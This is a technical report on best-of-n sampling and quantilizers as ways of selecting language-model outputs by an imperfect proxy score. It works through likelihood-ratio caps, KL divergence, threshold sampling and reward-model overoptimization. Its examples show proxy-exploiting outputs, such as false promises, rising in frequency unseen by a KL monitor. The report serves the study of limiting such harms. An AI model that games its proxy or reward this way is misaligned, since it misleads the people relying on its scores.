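|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | – | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 9.6% | 35% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Cap | 10 | 0.950 | 2.30 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.182-quantilizer | Average quantile | 5.5 | 0.909 | 1.70 | 5.5% | 45% |
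| 0.246-quantilizer | KL divergence | 4.07 | 0.877 | 1.40 | 4.1% | 59% |

People who describe best-of-10 as a 0.1-quantilizer are matching the caps, which is the right comparison for someone who wants to know the worst possible expected cost. Judged by how well its outputs score on the proxy, best-of-10 is closer to a quantilizer that draws from the top fifth, and judged by KL divergence, it is closer to one that draws from the top quarter. For large n, the quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-n has q close to 2.7/n and a cap of about 0.37n. A developer who treated the KL divergence of best-of-n as if it came from a quantilizer would therefore underestimate best-of-n's cap by a factor of almost three.

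### What the quantilizer is optimal for

The 0.1-quantilizer beat best-of-10 on average quantile when both had a cap of 10, meaning that neither could make any output more than 10 times as likely as it was before selection. Taylor proved more generally that no rule with a cap of 1/q has a higher average proxy score than the q-quantilizer.

Total probability is limited, and each output can receive only so much of it. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits by giving the best output as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left.

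A proof takes only a few lines. Let U(y) be the proxy score of output y, and let t be the score at the edge of the top fraction. Write z(y) for the probability that the quantilizer returns y, and s(y) for the probability under some other rule with the same cap. Now look at the product

(z(y) − s(y)) × (U(y) − t).

For outputs that score above t, the quantilizer gives the largest probability the cap allows, so neither factor is negative. For outputs that score below t, it gives probability zero, so neither factor is positive. At t itself, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all outputs. Since z and s each add up to 1, the terms with t cancel in the sum, leaving the quantilizer's average score minus the other rule's. The quantilizer's average score is therefore at least as high as the other rule's.

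The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if we replace each score by its quantile. The same rule therefore gives both the highest average score and the highest win rate for a given cap, and the developer needn't decide whether the raw scores are meaningful beyond their order.

Carey restates this theorem for the case where unmeasured benefits have a ceiling. For any strategy that stays within the support of the demonstrations, some pattern of unmeasured losses then makes it do no better than what a quantilizer with the same cap guarantees. The matching quantilizer for best-of-n has q = 1/n.

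The difference can be worth real money. Suppose the shop's score is in dollars and is spread evenly between 0 and 5 across the model's drafts, and the unmeasured cost of an unselected draft averages ten cents. Without selection, the shop can count on 2.50 dollars minus ten cents, or 2.40 dollars per reply. A q-quantilizer guarantees

5 − 2.5q − 0.10/q dollars,

which is highest at q = 0.2, where it is 4.00 dollars. Best-of-n guarantees

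5n/(n + 1) − 0.10n dollars,

which is highest at n = 6, where it is 3.69 dollars. In this example best-of-n gets about four fifths of the improvement that the best quantilizer can guarantee over no selection. Both rules also have a point beyond which stronger selection lowers the guarantee, because the possible cost rises faster than the score.

An operator who knows where the harmful outputs are in the ranking can sometimes do better than any quantilizer. If the shop knew that all false promises were in the top thousandth, it could leave out that thousandth.

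### What best-of-n is nearly optimal for

Gui and colleagues look for the rule with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. The likelihood ratio of the best rule grows exponentially with the quantile:

c·eᶜᵘ / (eᶜ − 1),

where the KL divergence determines the constant c. They then show that best-of-n comes very close to it. The largest gap in win rate is less than one percentage point, at n = 2, and it shrinks as n grows.

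Best-of-n is close to optimal because log u is close to u − 1 near the top of the ranking, which makes uⁿ⁻¹ close to the optimal curve, an exponential in u. The two curves differ noticeably only at lower quantiles, where neither rule puts much probability unless n is very small. At the KL divergence of best-of-10, Gui and colleagues' equations give an optimal win rate of 90.95 percent. Best-of-10 has a win rate of 90.91 percent, and the quantilizer with the same KL divergence has 87.7 percent. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n is close to optimal in their examples, and that it does better than sampling until an output passes a score threshold, which is a form of quantilization.

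Best-of-n isn't exactly optimal, and other methods can get closer for small n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of draws at random from a Poisson distribution. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimal rule's. The cost bound also holds for this method, with the average number of draws in place of n, as long as the number doesn't depend on the drafts' content.

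The quantilizer and best-of-n are good solutions to different problems. The goal in both is the highest win rate, but the quantilizer's problem limits the largest likelihood ratio, while best-of-n's limits the average log likelihood ratio (the KL divergence). Moving from best-of-10 to the exact KL optimum would raise the largest likelihood ratio, which a quantilizer is designed to limit, from 10 to about 11.

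#### Which limit matters for safety

Developers limit KL divergence mainly to preserve what the model already does well. Gui and colleagues want to improve one attribute of a model's replies, such as helpfulness, while changing the others as little as possible. They tested this on single-turn dialogues with eight draws per prompt, using average reply length as the attribute that should stay the same. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in length.

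They also have doubts about KL divergence as a measure. Two models can have the same KL divergence from the base model and behave very differently. They found large differences in reply length in their experiments that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. They see it as an advantage that best-of-n doesn't require estimating KL divergence.

For rare harms the problem is worse. Consider a rule that raises the share of false promises above one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other drafts alone. If x is the new share, the rule's KL divergence is

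x log(x/0.001) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/0.999).

This stays within 1.403 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-10, until x reaches 29 percent. A rule with the same KL divergence could send false promises 29 times as often as best-of-10 does. If the harm had a base probability of one in a million, such a rule could raise it to 13 percent, while best-of-10 would keep it at or below one in 100,000. A training method that reproduced only the KL divergence of best-of-n could therefore lose best-of-n's safety guarantee.

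#### Whose ranking decides who wins

Gui and colleagues' result also assumes that best-of-n selects by the true reward function. With an imperfect proxy, the theorem still describes how often the selected output has the higher proxy score, but a person comparing the same two outputs may prefer the other one. In the shop, a false promise would count as a win. Taylor's optimality theorem has the same restriction, since it is about maximizing the average proxy score.

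Gui and colleagues use win rate rather than average reward because people's comparisons show only which output is better, and stretching the scale of a reward model fitted to them wouldn't change any comparison. If the size of the reward does matter, the optimal rule for a given KL divergence instead multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of the raw score. This gives the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for. The rule has no fixed cap on how much it can raise an output's probability, because a high enough score can make even a rare output arbitrarily likely.

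Researchers also disagree about how good best-of-n is partly because some measure win rate and others measure expected reward. The earlier work that Sriraman and Block re-examine found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, whereas their own result is about win rate. This distinction doesn't apply when the reward has only two values, such as whether a program passes its tests, because expected reward is then a special case of win rate.

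### When the model has only a few likely outputs

The figures so far depend on the model almost never writing the same thing twice. Many papers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact for every model. Beirami and colleagues prove that when outputs are discrete, this formula and the win rate formula n/(n + 1) give only upper bounds.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten draws, the KL divergence is 0.685 nats, less than half of what the formula gives. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate cannot exceed 75 percent, because a single draw from the original model is also the better output half of the time, and the resulting tie counts as half a win.

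In this example, best-of-n and the quantilizer barely differ. A 0.1-quantilizer always returns the better output, and best-of-10 does so 1,023 times out of 1,024. Something similar will happen whenever a customer asks a shop's model a question it can answer only with yes or no.

The usual formulas are accurate for longer outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. With ten draws and no output more likely than one in a million, the KL formula is off by less than 0.0002 nats. But they also found prompts in an ordinary instruction dataset, such as "What is the capital of France?", for which the KL formula is inaccurate even with few draws. For that prompt, it was already noticeably too high at around 20 draws.

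The formula can only overstate the KL divergence, so papers that relied on it made best-of-n look worse than it was. An upper bound is still enough for some proofs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, uses it to relate best-of-n to the optimal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as outputs grow longer.

Another example from Beirami and colleagues is more worrying for safety. The model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. Between 20 and 100 draws, the KL divergence hardly changes, rising from about 1.37 to 1.41 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. It starts to climb again only when there are enough draws to find the rare output, and it eventually approaches log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If that rare output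 is an exploit of the proxy, its probability rises from 20 to 99.5 times its base value between 20 and 100 draws, while a developer watching the KL divergence sees almost no change.

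## How closely can sampling approximate a quantilizer, and at what cost?

A developer can approximate a quantilizer very closely with the same model and proxy used for best-of-n. Drawing 100 candidates and picking at random among the best ten gives nearly the same results as a 0.1-quantilizer. Sampling until a candidate reaches the cutoff score for the top fraction q of the model's outputs gives a q-quantilizer exactly. With either method, the number of draws grows in proportion to 1/q, so very small values of q are impractical.

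### Picking at random from the best few

Top-k selection changes only the last step of best-of-n:

1. Draw N candidates independently from the base distribution.
2. Rank them by the proxy.
3. Return one of the k highest scorers, each with probability 1/k.

With k = 1, this is best-of-n. Forum commenters have suggested using a larger k to run a quantilizer on a language model. One recalls that the approximation has good guarantees but doesn't remember what they are.

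The cap is N/k, and the proof (original arithmetic) takes only a few lines. The first candidate drawn is a given output y with probability p(y). If it is y, the rule returns it with probability 1/k or not at all, depending on whether it makes the shortlist. The first candidate therefore adds at most p(y)/k to the chance that the rule returns y. The same goes for each of the N candidates, so

s(y) ≤ (N/k) × p(y).

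The bound does not depend on how the drafts are ranked. It would hold even if the disgruntled employee chose which ten of the 100 drafts went on the shortlist, provided that he could not influence the random pick from it.

For the average quantile, note that N independent draws divide the quantile scale into N + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The best draw has an average quantile of 1 − 1/(N + 1), the next best 1 − 2/(N + 1), and so on. Averaging over the best k gives

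1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)).

All the rules in this table have a cap of 10:

| Rule | Draws | Average quantile | Returns from outside the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 35% |
| Random pick from the best 2 of 20 | 20 | 0.929 | 26% |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 100 | 100 | 0.946 | 12% |
| Random pick from the best 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.950 | 4% |
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | – | 0.950 | 0% |

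Picking at random from the top 10 of 100 draws, instead of taking the top 1 of 10, raises the average quantile from 0.909 to 0.946 but takes ten times as many draws. For the top k of N draws, the shortfall from the exact quantilizer is (1 − q)/(2(N + 1)), where q = k/N, so doubling the draws at a fixed q roughly halves it.

The extra draws don't protect against harmful drafts at the very top of the ranking. If drafts with the false promise outscore all others, a random pick from the best 10 of 100 sends such a draft in 1 percent of replies, very slightly more often than best-of-10 does. The extra draws help when the harmful drafts rank just below the cut-off. If every draft between quantiles 0.8 and 0.9 is harmful, best-of-10 sends one of them 24 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a random pick from the best 10 of 100 and 4 percent for a random pick from the best 100 of 1,000.

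A shop could also use extra draws to lower the cap. Picking at random from the best three of 20 gives an average quantile of 0.905, about the same as best-of-10, but lowers the cap from 10 to 6.7. The exact quantilizer with the same average quantile as best-of-10 has a cap of 5.5, so doubling the draws achieves most of the possible reduction.

### Sampling until a draw passes a cut-off

Threshold sampling follows the quantilizer's definition more directly. The shop would do the following:

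1. Draw a calibration batch of, say, 100 drafts and score them.
2. Set a cut-off score that about a tenth of them exceed.
3. Draw new drafts one at a time and send the first that reaches the cut-off.

Beirami and colleagues analyse the last step, with a cut-off fixed in advance, under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a share w of the base distribution reaches the cut-off, the method takes 1/w draws on average and makes every passing output 1/w times as likely. It is therefore a w-quantilizer, which is the q-quantilizer the developer wanted if w equals q.

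When scores are coarse, there may be no cut-off that accepts the right share of drafts. In the earlier example with star ratings, 4 percent of drafts got five stars and 20 percent got four. Requiring five stars gives a cap of 25, and accepting four-star drafts as well gives a cap of about 4.2. To get a 0.1-quantilizer, the shop would accept every five-star draft and each four-star draft with probability 0.3.

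#### Errors in the cut-off

The cap is 1/w, where w is the share of drafts that reach the cut-off, whatever q the developer intended. If only 7 percent of drafts reach a cut-off meant for the top tenth, the cap is 14.3 instead of 10. Errors in the two directions don't cancel. A cut-off that is equally likely to admit 5 or 15 percent of drafts admits 10 percent on average, but the average cap is 13.3.

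If the cut-off is the eleventh-highest score in a batch of 100, the average of 1/w is exactly 10. The tenth-highest score seems the more natural choice, but it gives an average of 11.1. If a shop used the highest score, both the average of 1/w and the average waiting time would be infinite.

Threshold sampling with the eleventh-highest score as the cut-off gives exactly the same distribution of outputs as picking at random from the best ten of 100 drafts. Given that score, the ten drafts above it are independent draws from the region above the cut-off, so a random pick from them has the same distribution as a new draw from that region. A shop that needs only one reply should therefore pick from the ten it already has. A separate cut-off saves draws when many customers ask the same question and the shop can reuse the cut-off.

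The cut-off usually has to change with the question. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that raw scores from reward models trained on preferences aren't comparable across prompts. A single cut-off might admit half the drafts for one question and one in a thousand for another. Their method fits a statistical model on other prompts and uses it to predict the quantile of the best draft so far.

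The shop can also check its cut-off in use by counting draws. The average number of draws per reply is 1/w, so if the shop expected ten and averages 30, its cap is about 30.

#### How it compares with best-of-n

At a given KL divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate, but Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of compute. Rewind-and-repeat reaches a 95 percent win rate with an average of ten draws, while best-of-n needs 19. As the win rate rises, the average number of draws rewind-and-repeat needs approaches half the number for best-of-n, but this comparison leaves out the compute needed to find the cut-off.

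Threshold sampling is slower, however, because each draw depends on the previous score, whereas best-of-n can generate all its candidates in parallel. At q = 0.1, about one reply in a hundred needs more than 43 draws. Jacobson and colleagues consider one-at-a-time sampling impractical for systems that serve many users at once. They use at most two batches, and draw the second only if the best score in the first is below a set minimum, which is lower when the first batch took a long time. In simulations, this matched best-of-n's reward with a lower combined total of generations and waiting time.

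They also note that when a developer knows the distribution of scores and each draw has a fixed cost, the best policy is to stop at the first draft that reaches a fixed threshold. A developer who only wants to save compute may therefore build a quantilizer by accident. If the best draft so far is at quantile u, one more draw raises that quantile by (1 − u)²/2 on average, so drawing again is worthwhile only while that gain exceeds the cost. If a draw costs the equivalent of half a percentage point of quantile, the developer should stop once a draft reaches quantile 0.9, which gives a 0.1-quantilizer.

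A practical system also needs a limit on the number of draws. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a general form of rejection sampling that returns an ordinary draw from the base distribution if no trial succeeds. This fallback never breaks the quantilizer's cap. For a fixed probability of failure, the method's running time grows in proportion to the largest likelihood ratio of the target distribution to the base distribution, which is 1/q for a quantilizer.

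When the limit runs out, a shop could instead send the best draft it has seen. This is a simple way to combine best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which Beirami and colleagues suggest as future work. Suppose the shop knows the cut-off for the top tenth and draws at most ten drafts. It sends the first one that passes, or the best of the ten if none does. By this report's own calculation, this rule takes 6.5 draws on average and has a cap of 6.5 and an average quantile of 0.904. Best-of-10 has an average quantile of 0.909, but it always takes ten draws and has a cap of 10. A developer who knows the cut-off and can wait for one draft at a time therefore loses very little in average quantile by stopping early.

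### Conditioning a model on a high score

A model can also learn to produce high-scoring outputs directly. Developers attach a score to each training example, train the model to write outputs that fit a given score, and then ask for a score in the top tenth. If the model learned this perfectly, it would be a quantilizer that needs only one draw per reply, because its outputs would follow the base distribution restricted to the top tenth.

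A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that quantilizing is trivial when the training data include rewards, since one can ask the model for a reward in the top 5 percent of those seen so far. Internet text has no such labels. Jermyn considers asking the model to write as "a good and extremely capable person", which may well improve the output. But nobody knows how much more likely such a prompt makes any given output, so it gives no cap on that increase.

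The exact conditional distribution is hard to get when a task involves long sequences of actions. *Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), a project proposal for the research programme AI Safety Camp, suggests approximating it with reinforcement learning. The method would replace the sharp cut-off with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the chosen score and gets steeper as training goes on. The curve never goes above 1, so there is still a cap: no output can become more than 1/a times as likely as under the base distribution, where a is the curve's average height over that distribution.

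That cap applies to the distribution the training aims for, which a trained network only approximates, as in Carey's experiments. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same difficulty in finding a model's low-scoring outputs. Exact sampling below a score threshold is generally intractable, so the method trains another language model to propose candidates and takes approximate samples from those.

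### How much selection can add

Researchers often express likelihood ratios in *bits*, where each bit is a doubling, so capping the ratio at n allows at most log₂(n) bits. Best-of-64 therefore adds at most 6 bits. A seventh bit takes another 64 draws, and reaching 20 bits takes about a million draws in total. If each draw costs a tenth of a cent, best-of-64 costs 6.4 cents per reply and best-of-a-million costs $1,000.

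Conditioning moves much of this computation into training. Collecting 1,000 training examples from the top thousandth of scored outputs takes about a million outputs. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests avoiding repeated sampling by training a student model on filtered data, but the filtering requires just as many outputs per training example.

Jermyn concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with using a larger model or training for longer. He also thinks it offers little safety advantage at a given level of power, because whatever makes the quantilizer more capable than its base distribution also makes it more dangerous. His first conclusion is convincing for 20 bits but less so for two or three. Bhandari and colleagues' coding agents chose among only four or eight actions per turn, and their accuracy still rose noticeably, though a stronger model did the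 choosing.

#### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

The *Quantilization* index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong includes a more radical argument from November 2021, in which the user itaibn0 claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. A 1/64-quantilizer would then be roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can send six bits.

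The argument has two halves, each of which holds up to a constant number of extra bits. Write n for the number of bits.

- The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, and a strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up about 1/2ⁿ of them. The optimizer's best n-bit strategy then fills a share of about 1/2ⁿ on its own. If q is no larger than that share, everything in the top fraction q is at least as good as that strategy.
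- The optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. Use a fixed pseudo-random generator to produce a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. Among the first few times 2ⁿ entries, at least one is almost certainly in the top 1/2ⁿ. The optimizer can name it by giving its number, which takes about n bits.

The second half is very close to best-of-n, since choosing one of 64 drafts means sending a six-bit number. Itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were generally not satisfied with it.

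Commenters replied that the base distribution limits how safe or capable a quantilizer can be. One gave the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee. Almost all random motor commands just make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to achieve anything. But if the base distribution comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their actions will do better than they do. The commenter accepts that this is technically equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can send only two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed.

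I think this reply is right only if the base distribution is held fixed, because the first half of itaibn0's argument assumes that any strategy with a short description is fairly common.

If the base distribution models human behaviour, a dangerous action may be very improbable even when a short program could carry it out, because people almost never write that program. Making an action likely takes about log2(1/p) bits of selection, where p is the action's probability under the base distribution. An action with a base probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits, and best-of-64 can raise its probability to at most 6.4 percent. An action with a base probability of one in a trillion takes about 40 bits, and best-of-64 leaves its probability below one in ten billion.

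## What happens when the proxy is most wrong about its highest scorers?

If the proxy's scores are far too high for its top-ranked candidates, drawing more candidates eventually makes the selected output worse. Lowering q in a quantilizer has the same effect, because it also concentrates the choice at the top of the ranking. The cap on the likelihood ratio limits how fast the damage can grow with n or 1/q, even when a few of the proxy's errors are very large.

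### Why more draws can lower true quality

Any proxy that makes random errors tends to overrate the outputs it ranks highest. Most drafts at the top are there partly because they are good and partly because the proxy's error raised their scores. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution. The highest-scoring of ten drafts then has a true quality that is on average 1.1 standard deviations above that of a typical draft, and the proxy overrates it by another 1.1. With 1,000 drafts, both figures are about 2.3.

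The overrating has doubled, but the gain in true quality has doubled too, so overrating alone doesn't cause overoptimization. More draws do harm only if average true quality falls as the score rises, at least near the top of the ranking.

This happens in the shop. Suppose again that scores are in dollars and spread evenly between 0 and 5. The score is accurate for honest drafts, but it misses the 100-dollar cost of the false promises, which make up the top thousandth of the ranking. The average true value of a reply is then 5n/(n + 1) − 100(1 − 0.999ⁿ) dollars:

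| Draws | Average true value per reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.40 |
| 6 | $3.69 |
| 10 | $3.55 |
| 25 | $2.34 |
| 100 | −$4.57 |
| 1,000 | −$58.24 |

The value peaks at six draws, and with 25 or more the shop would do better not to select at all. The average score rises throughout, so a shop that tracked only the score would not notice the value falling.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. For best-of-n, a short derivation (original arithmetic) shows why. Let Q(u) be average true quality at quantile u, and suppose it rises up to some quantile m and falls after that. Let A(n) be the average true quality under best-of-n. Integrating the earlier formula for A(n) by parts gives

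A(n + 1) − A(n) = ∫ Q′(u) · uⁿ(1 − u) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The part of the integral below m is positive and the part above m is negative. Raising n by one multiplies the integrand at each u by u, so the positive part shrinks to less than m times its previous size and the negative part to more than m times its previous size. Therefore, once an extra draw does harm, every further draw does too. The negative part outweighs the positive part if n is large enough, however short the stretch of falling quality at the top.

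Lowering a quantilizer's q removes the lowest-scoring outputs from the top fraction it samples, which helps only if those outputs are worse on average than the ones that remain. In the shop, a 0.01-quantilizer loses about $5.03 per reply, slightly more than best-of-100.

### What the experiments found

The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve is expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, selected outputs by the proxies, and measured how the gold model scored the results. Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gain in gold reward:

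gain = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain first grows in proportion to d, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline takes many draws. If the gold reward peaked at 100 draws, the gain would return to zero at around five million.

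Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the outputs and to overoptimize them. But the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods, which suggests that the fall in gold score comes mainly from the proxy rather than from taking the best draw.

Earlier work found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n they tried.

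That peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 percent, so more data raises the peak slowly. The fit was excellent (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but are less decisive about the exact logarithmic form.

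Aouad and colleagues also have a theory for this pattern, in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, no selection rule with KL divergence K can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes the logarithm, further selection can't add anything, because the comparisons contain too little information to tell the best responses apart. The paper concludes that the KL limit should grow like log(pM). For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this means n should grow at most linearly with the number of comparisons.

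The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy used to show that the limit is attainable scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Selecting on this proxy can't reduce average true reward, because the average score equals the average true reward. When true quality falls with more draws, the proxy's highest scores must differ from the expected true reward given the data.

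### A bound that grows with the square root of n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove how badly best-of-n can do in this case. They measure the proxy's quality by its mean squared error on the base distribution, ε². They compare best-of-n with a comparator, which can be any other distribution of outputs one might wish to match. The *regret* is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-n.

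The result also depends on how well the base covers the comparator. Write C for the comparator's average likelihood ratio, taken over its own outputs, and R for the highest possible reward. Once n is larger than roughly C·log(R/ε), the regret of best-of-n is, up to constant factors, at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output that the proxy badly overrates. The best compromise between the two is an n of about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3).

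#### How the growing term follows from the cap

Let e(y) be the proxy's error on output y, and write p(y) and s(y) for the output's probability before and after selection. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(sum of s(y)|e(y)|)² ≤ (sum of s(y)²/p(y)) × (sum of p(y)e(y)²).

The last factor is ε². The one before it is the average of the likelihood ratio s(y)/p(y) over selected outputs, which can't exceed the cap of n. The average size of the error after selection is therefore at most √(n·ε²). Huang and colleagues prove the cap as part of proving this result. They use no other property of best-of-n in this step, so replacing n with 1/q gives the limit for a q-quantilizer.

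The limit for best-of-n is a little too high. If outputs don't tie, the likelihood ratio averages n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With ten draws, the average error is at most 2.3ε. The limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 3.2ε, because its likelihood ratio is 10 for every output it returns.

The earlier bound on expected cost also applies to errors. After selection, their average size is at most n times what it was before. Whether this bound or the square-root bound is tighter depends on the errors. In the shop, the average error before selection is ten cents and ε is 3.16 dollars, so at ten draws the cost bound is one dollar and the square-root bound is ten dollars. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one dollar, their average size before selection would be 80 cents. At 100 draws, the cost bound would then be 80 dollars and the square-root bound ten dollars.

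#### An example where best-of-n does this badly

Huang and colleagues also prove that regret can really be as large as the growing term, apart from a constant factor. Their proof uses a model with only three possible outputs. Here is that construction for n = 100 and ε = 0.05:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 50% | 1 | 0.95 |
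| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

Best-of-100 returns an overrated output whenever the batch contains one, which happens in 39 percent of batches. Its average true reward is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for best-of-8 and 0.50 for best-of-1,000, which is about the same as with no selection. A 0.01-quantilizer averages slightly less than best-of-100, at 0.75, because overrated outputs make up half of the top hundredth it samples from.

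Huang and colleagues choose the overrated output's probability to suit the number of draws, n. In this example, the output is rare enough to keep ε small but common enough to appear in many batches of 100. For another n, the proof uses a different probability and a different error. It shows that the bound is tight at each n for some proxy, but no single proxy makes regret keep growing like √n. With the proxy in this example, regret never exceeds about 0.5.

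#### How much a better method could gain

No selection method can entirely avoid the effects of the proxy's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, however many draws it uses, there is a case where its regret is at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. Best-of-n can do worse. For every n, there is a case where its regret is about ε^(2/3), even though C stays small. If ε is 0.001, best-of-n can have a regret of 0.01 where an ideal method would have 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

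The batch size n has to be large enough for the batch to contain good outputs but small enough to keep out overrated ones, and in some cases no value of n does both.

Best-of-n does much better if the comparator's largest likelihood ratio, not just its average one, is small. Suppose the comparator is a q-quantilizer that ranks outputs by their true reward. Its likelihood ratio is 1/q for everything it returns, so the largest and the average are the same. Huang and colleagues' theorem for this case implies that with about log(R/ε)/q draws, best-of-n loses at most about √(ε²·log(R/ε)/q) compared with this quantilizer. No method can guarantee a smaller loss, up to the logarithm, so best-of-n is a nearly optimal way to compete with such a quantilizer when the proxy is imperfect.

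### Weighting outputs by how far they pass a threshold

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two jobs. It aims for a fixed distribution in which the likelihood ratio of an output y is

max{0, (score(y) − λ)/β}.

The developer chooses β, and λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below λ are never selected, as with a quantilizer. Above λ, the likelihood ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas a quantilizer's is constant above its threshold. A larger β lowers λ and makes the selection milder.

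In practice the method works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Go through a set of n outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ.
3. Return the first output accepted. If none is, return one more draw from the base distribution.

Extra draws don't make this selection any stronger. They improve the estimate of λ and reduce the chance that no output passes, and once the method accepts an output it ignores the rest. That is why the guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. For any fixed β and a large enough n, regret is at most, up to constants,

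√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

With β set to ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C·ε²), which matches the limit for any method. The guarantee only sets a floor on performance, so if the method starts above that floor, more draws may still lower its performance, though never below the floor. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

The method needs about R/β draws, ignoring a logarithm, because its largest likelihood ratio is at most about R/β. An exact sampler for the KL-regularized rule, which weights outputs by an exponential of the score, can need exp(R/β) draws. When R/β is 20, the method needs tens of draws, while the exact sampler can need hundreds of millions.

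The new rule is a close relative of the quantilizer and best-of-n. A quantilizer gets the highest average score for a given cap, and best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. InferenceTimePessimism gets the highest average score for a given average likelihood ratio, which is the quantity that determined the growing term above. But the three rules may differ very little in practice. The next table is original arithmetic. It assumes evenly spread scores and sets each rule to an average quantile of 0.909, the same as best-of-10:

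| Rule | Largest likelihood ratio | Average likelihood ratio | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.29ε |
| 0.182-quantilizer | 5.5 | 5.50 | 2.35ε |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 7.3 | 4.89 | 2.21ε |

A developer who knows only the proxy's mean squared error has little reason to prefer one of these rules to another. The rules differ more in the cap, which matters for rare and severe harm, and the quantilizer has the best cap.

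#### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n on three sets of questions with definite answers: about 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 harder problems from MATH. They used four reward models as proxies, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is several times that size. The base models were small language models from 2023 and 2024. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 answers and then repeatedly took random subsets.

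With OASST as the proxy, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with n and then fell, while the average score kept rising. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, compared with no selection, at 8,192 draws:

| Base model | OASST: best-of-n | OASST: InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM: best-of-n | ARMO-RM: InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
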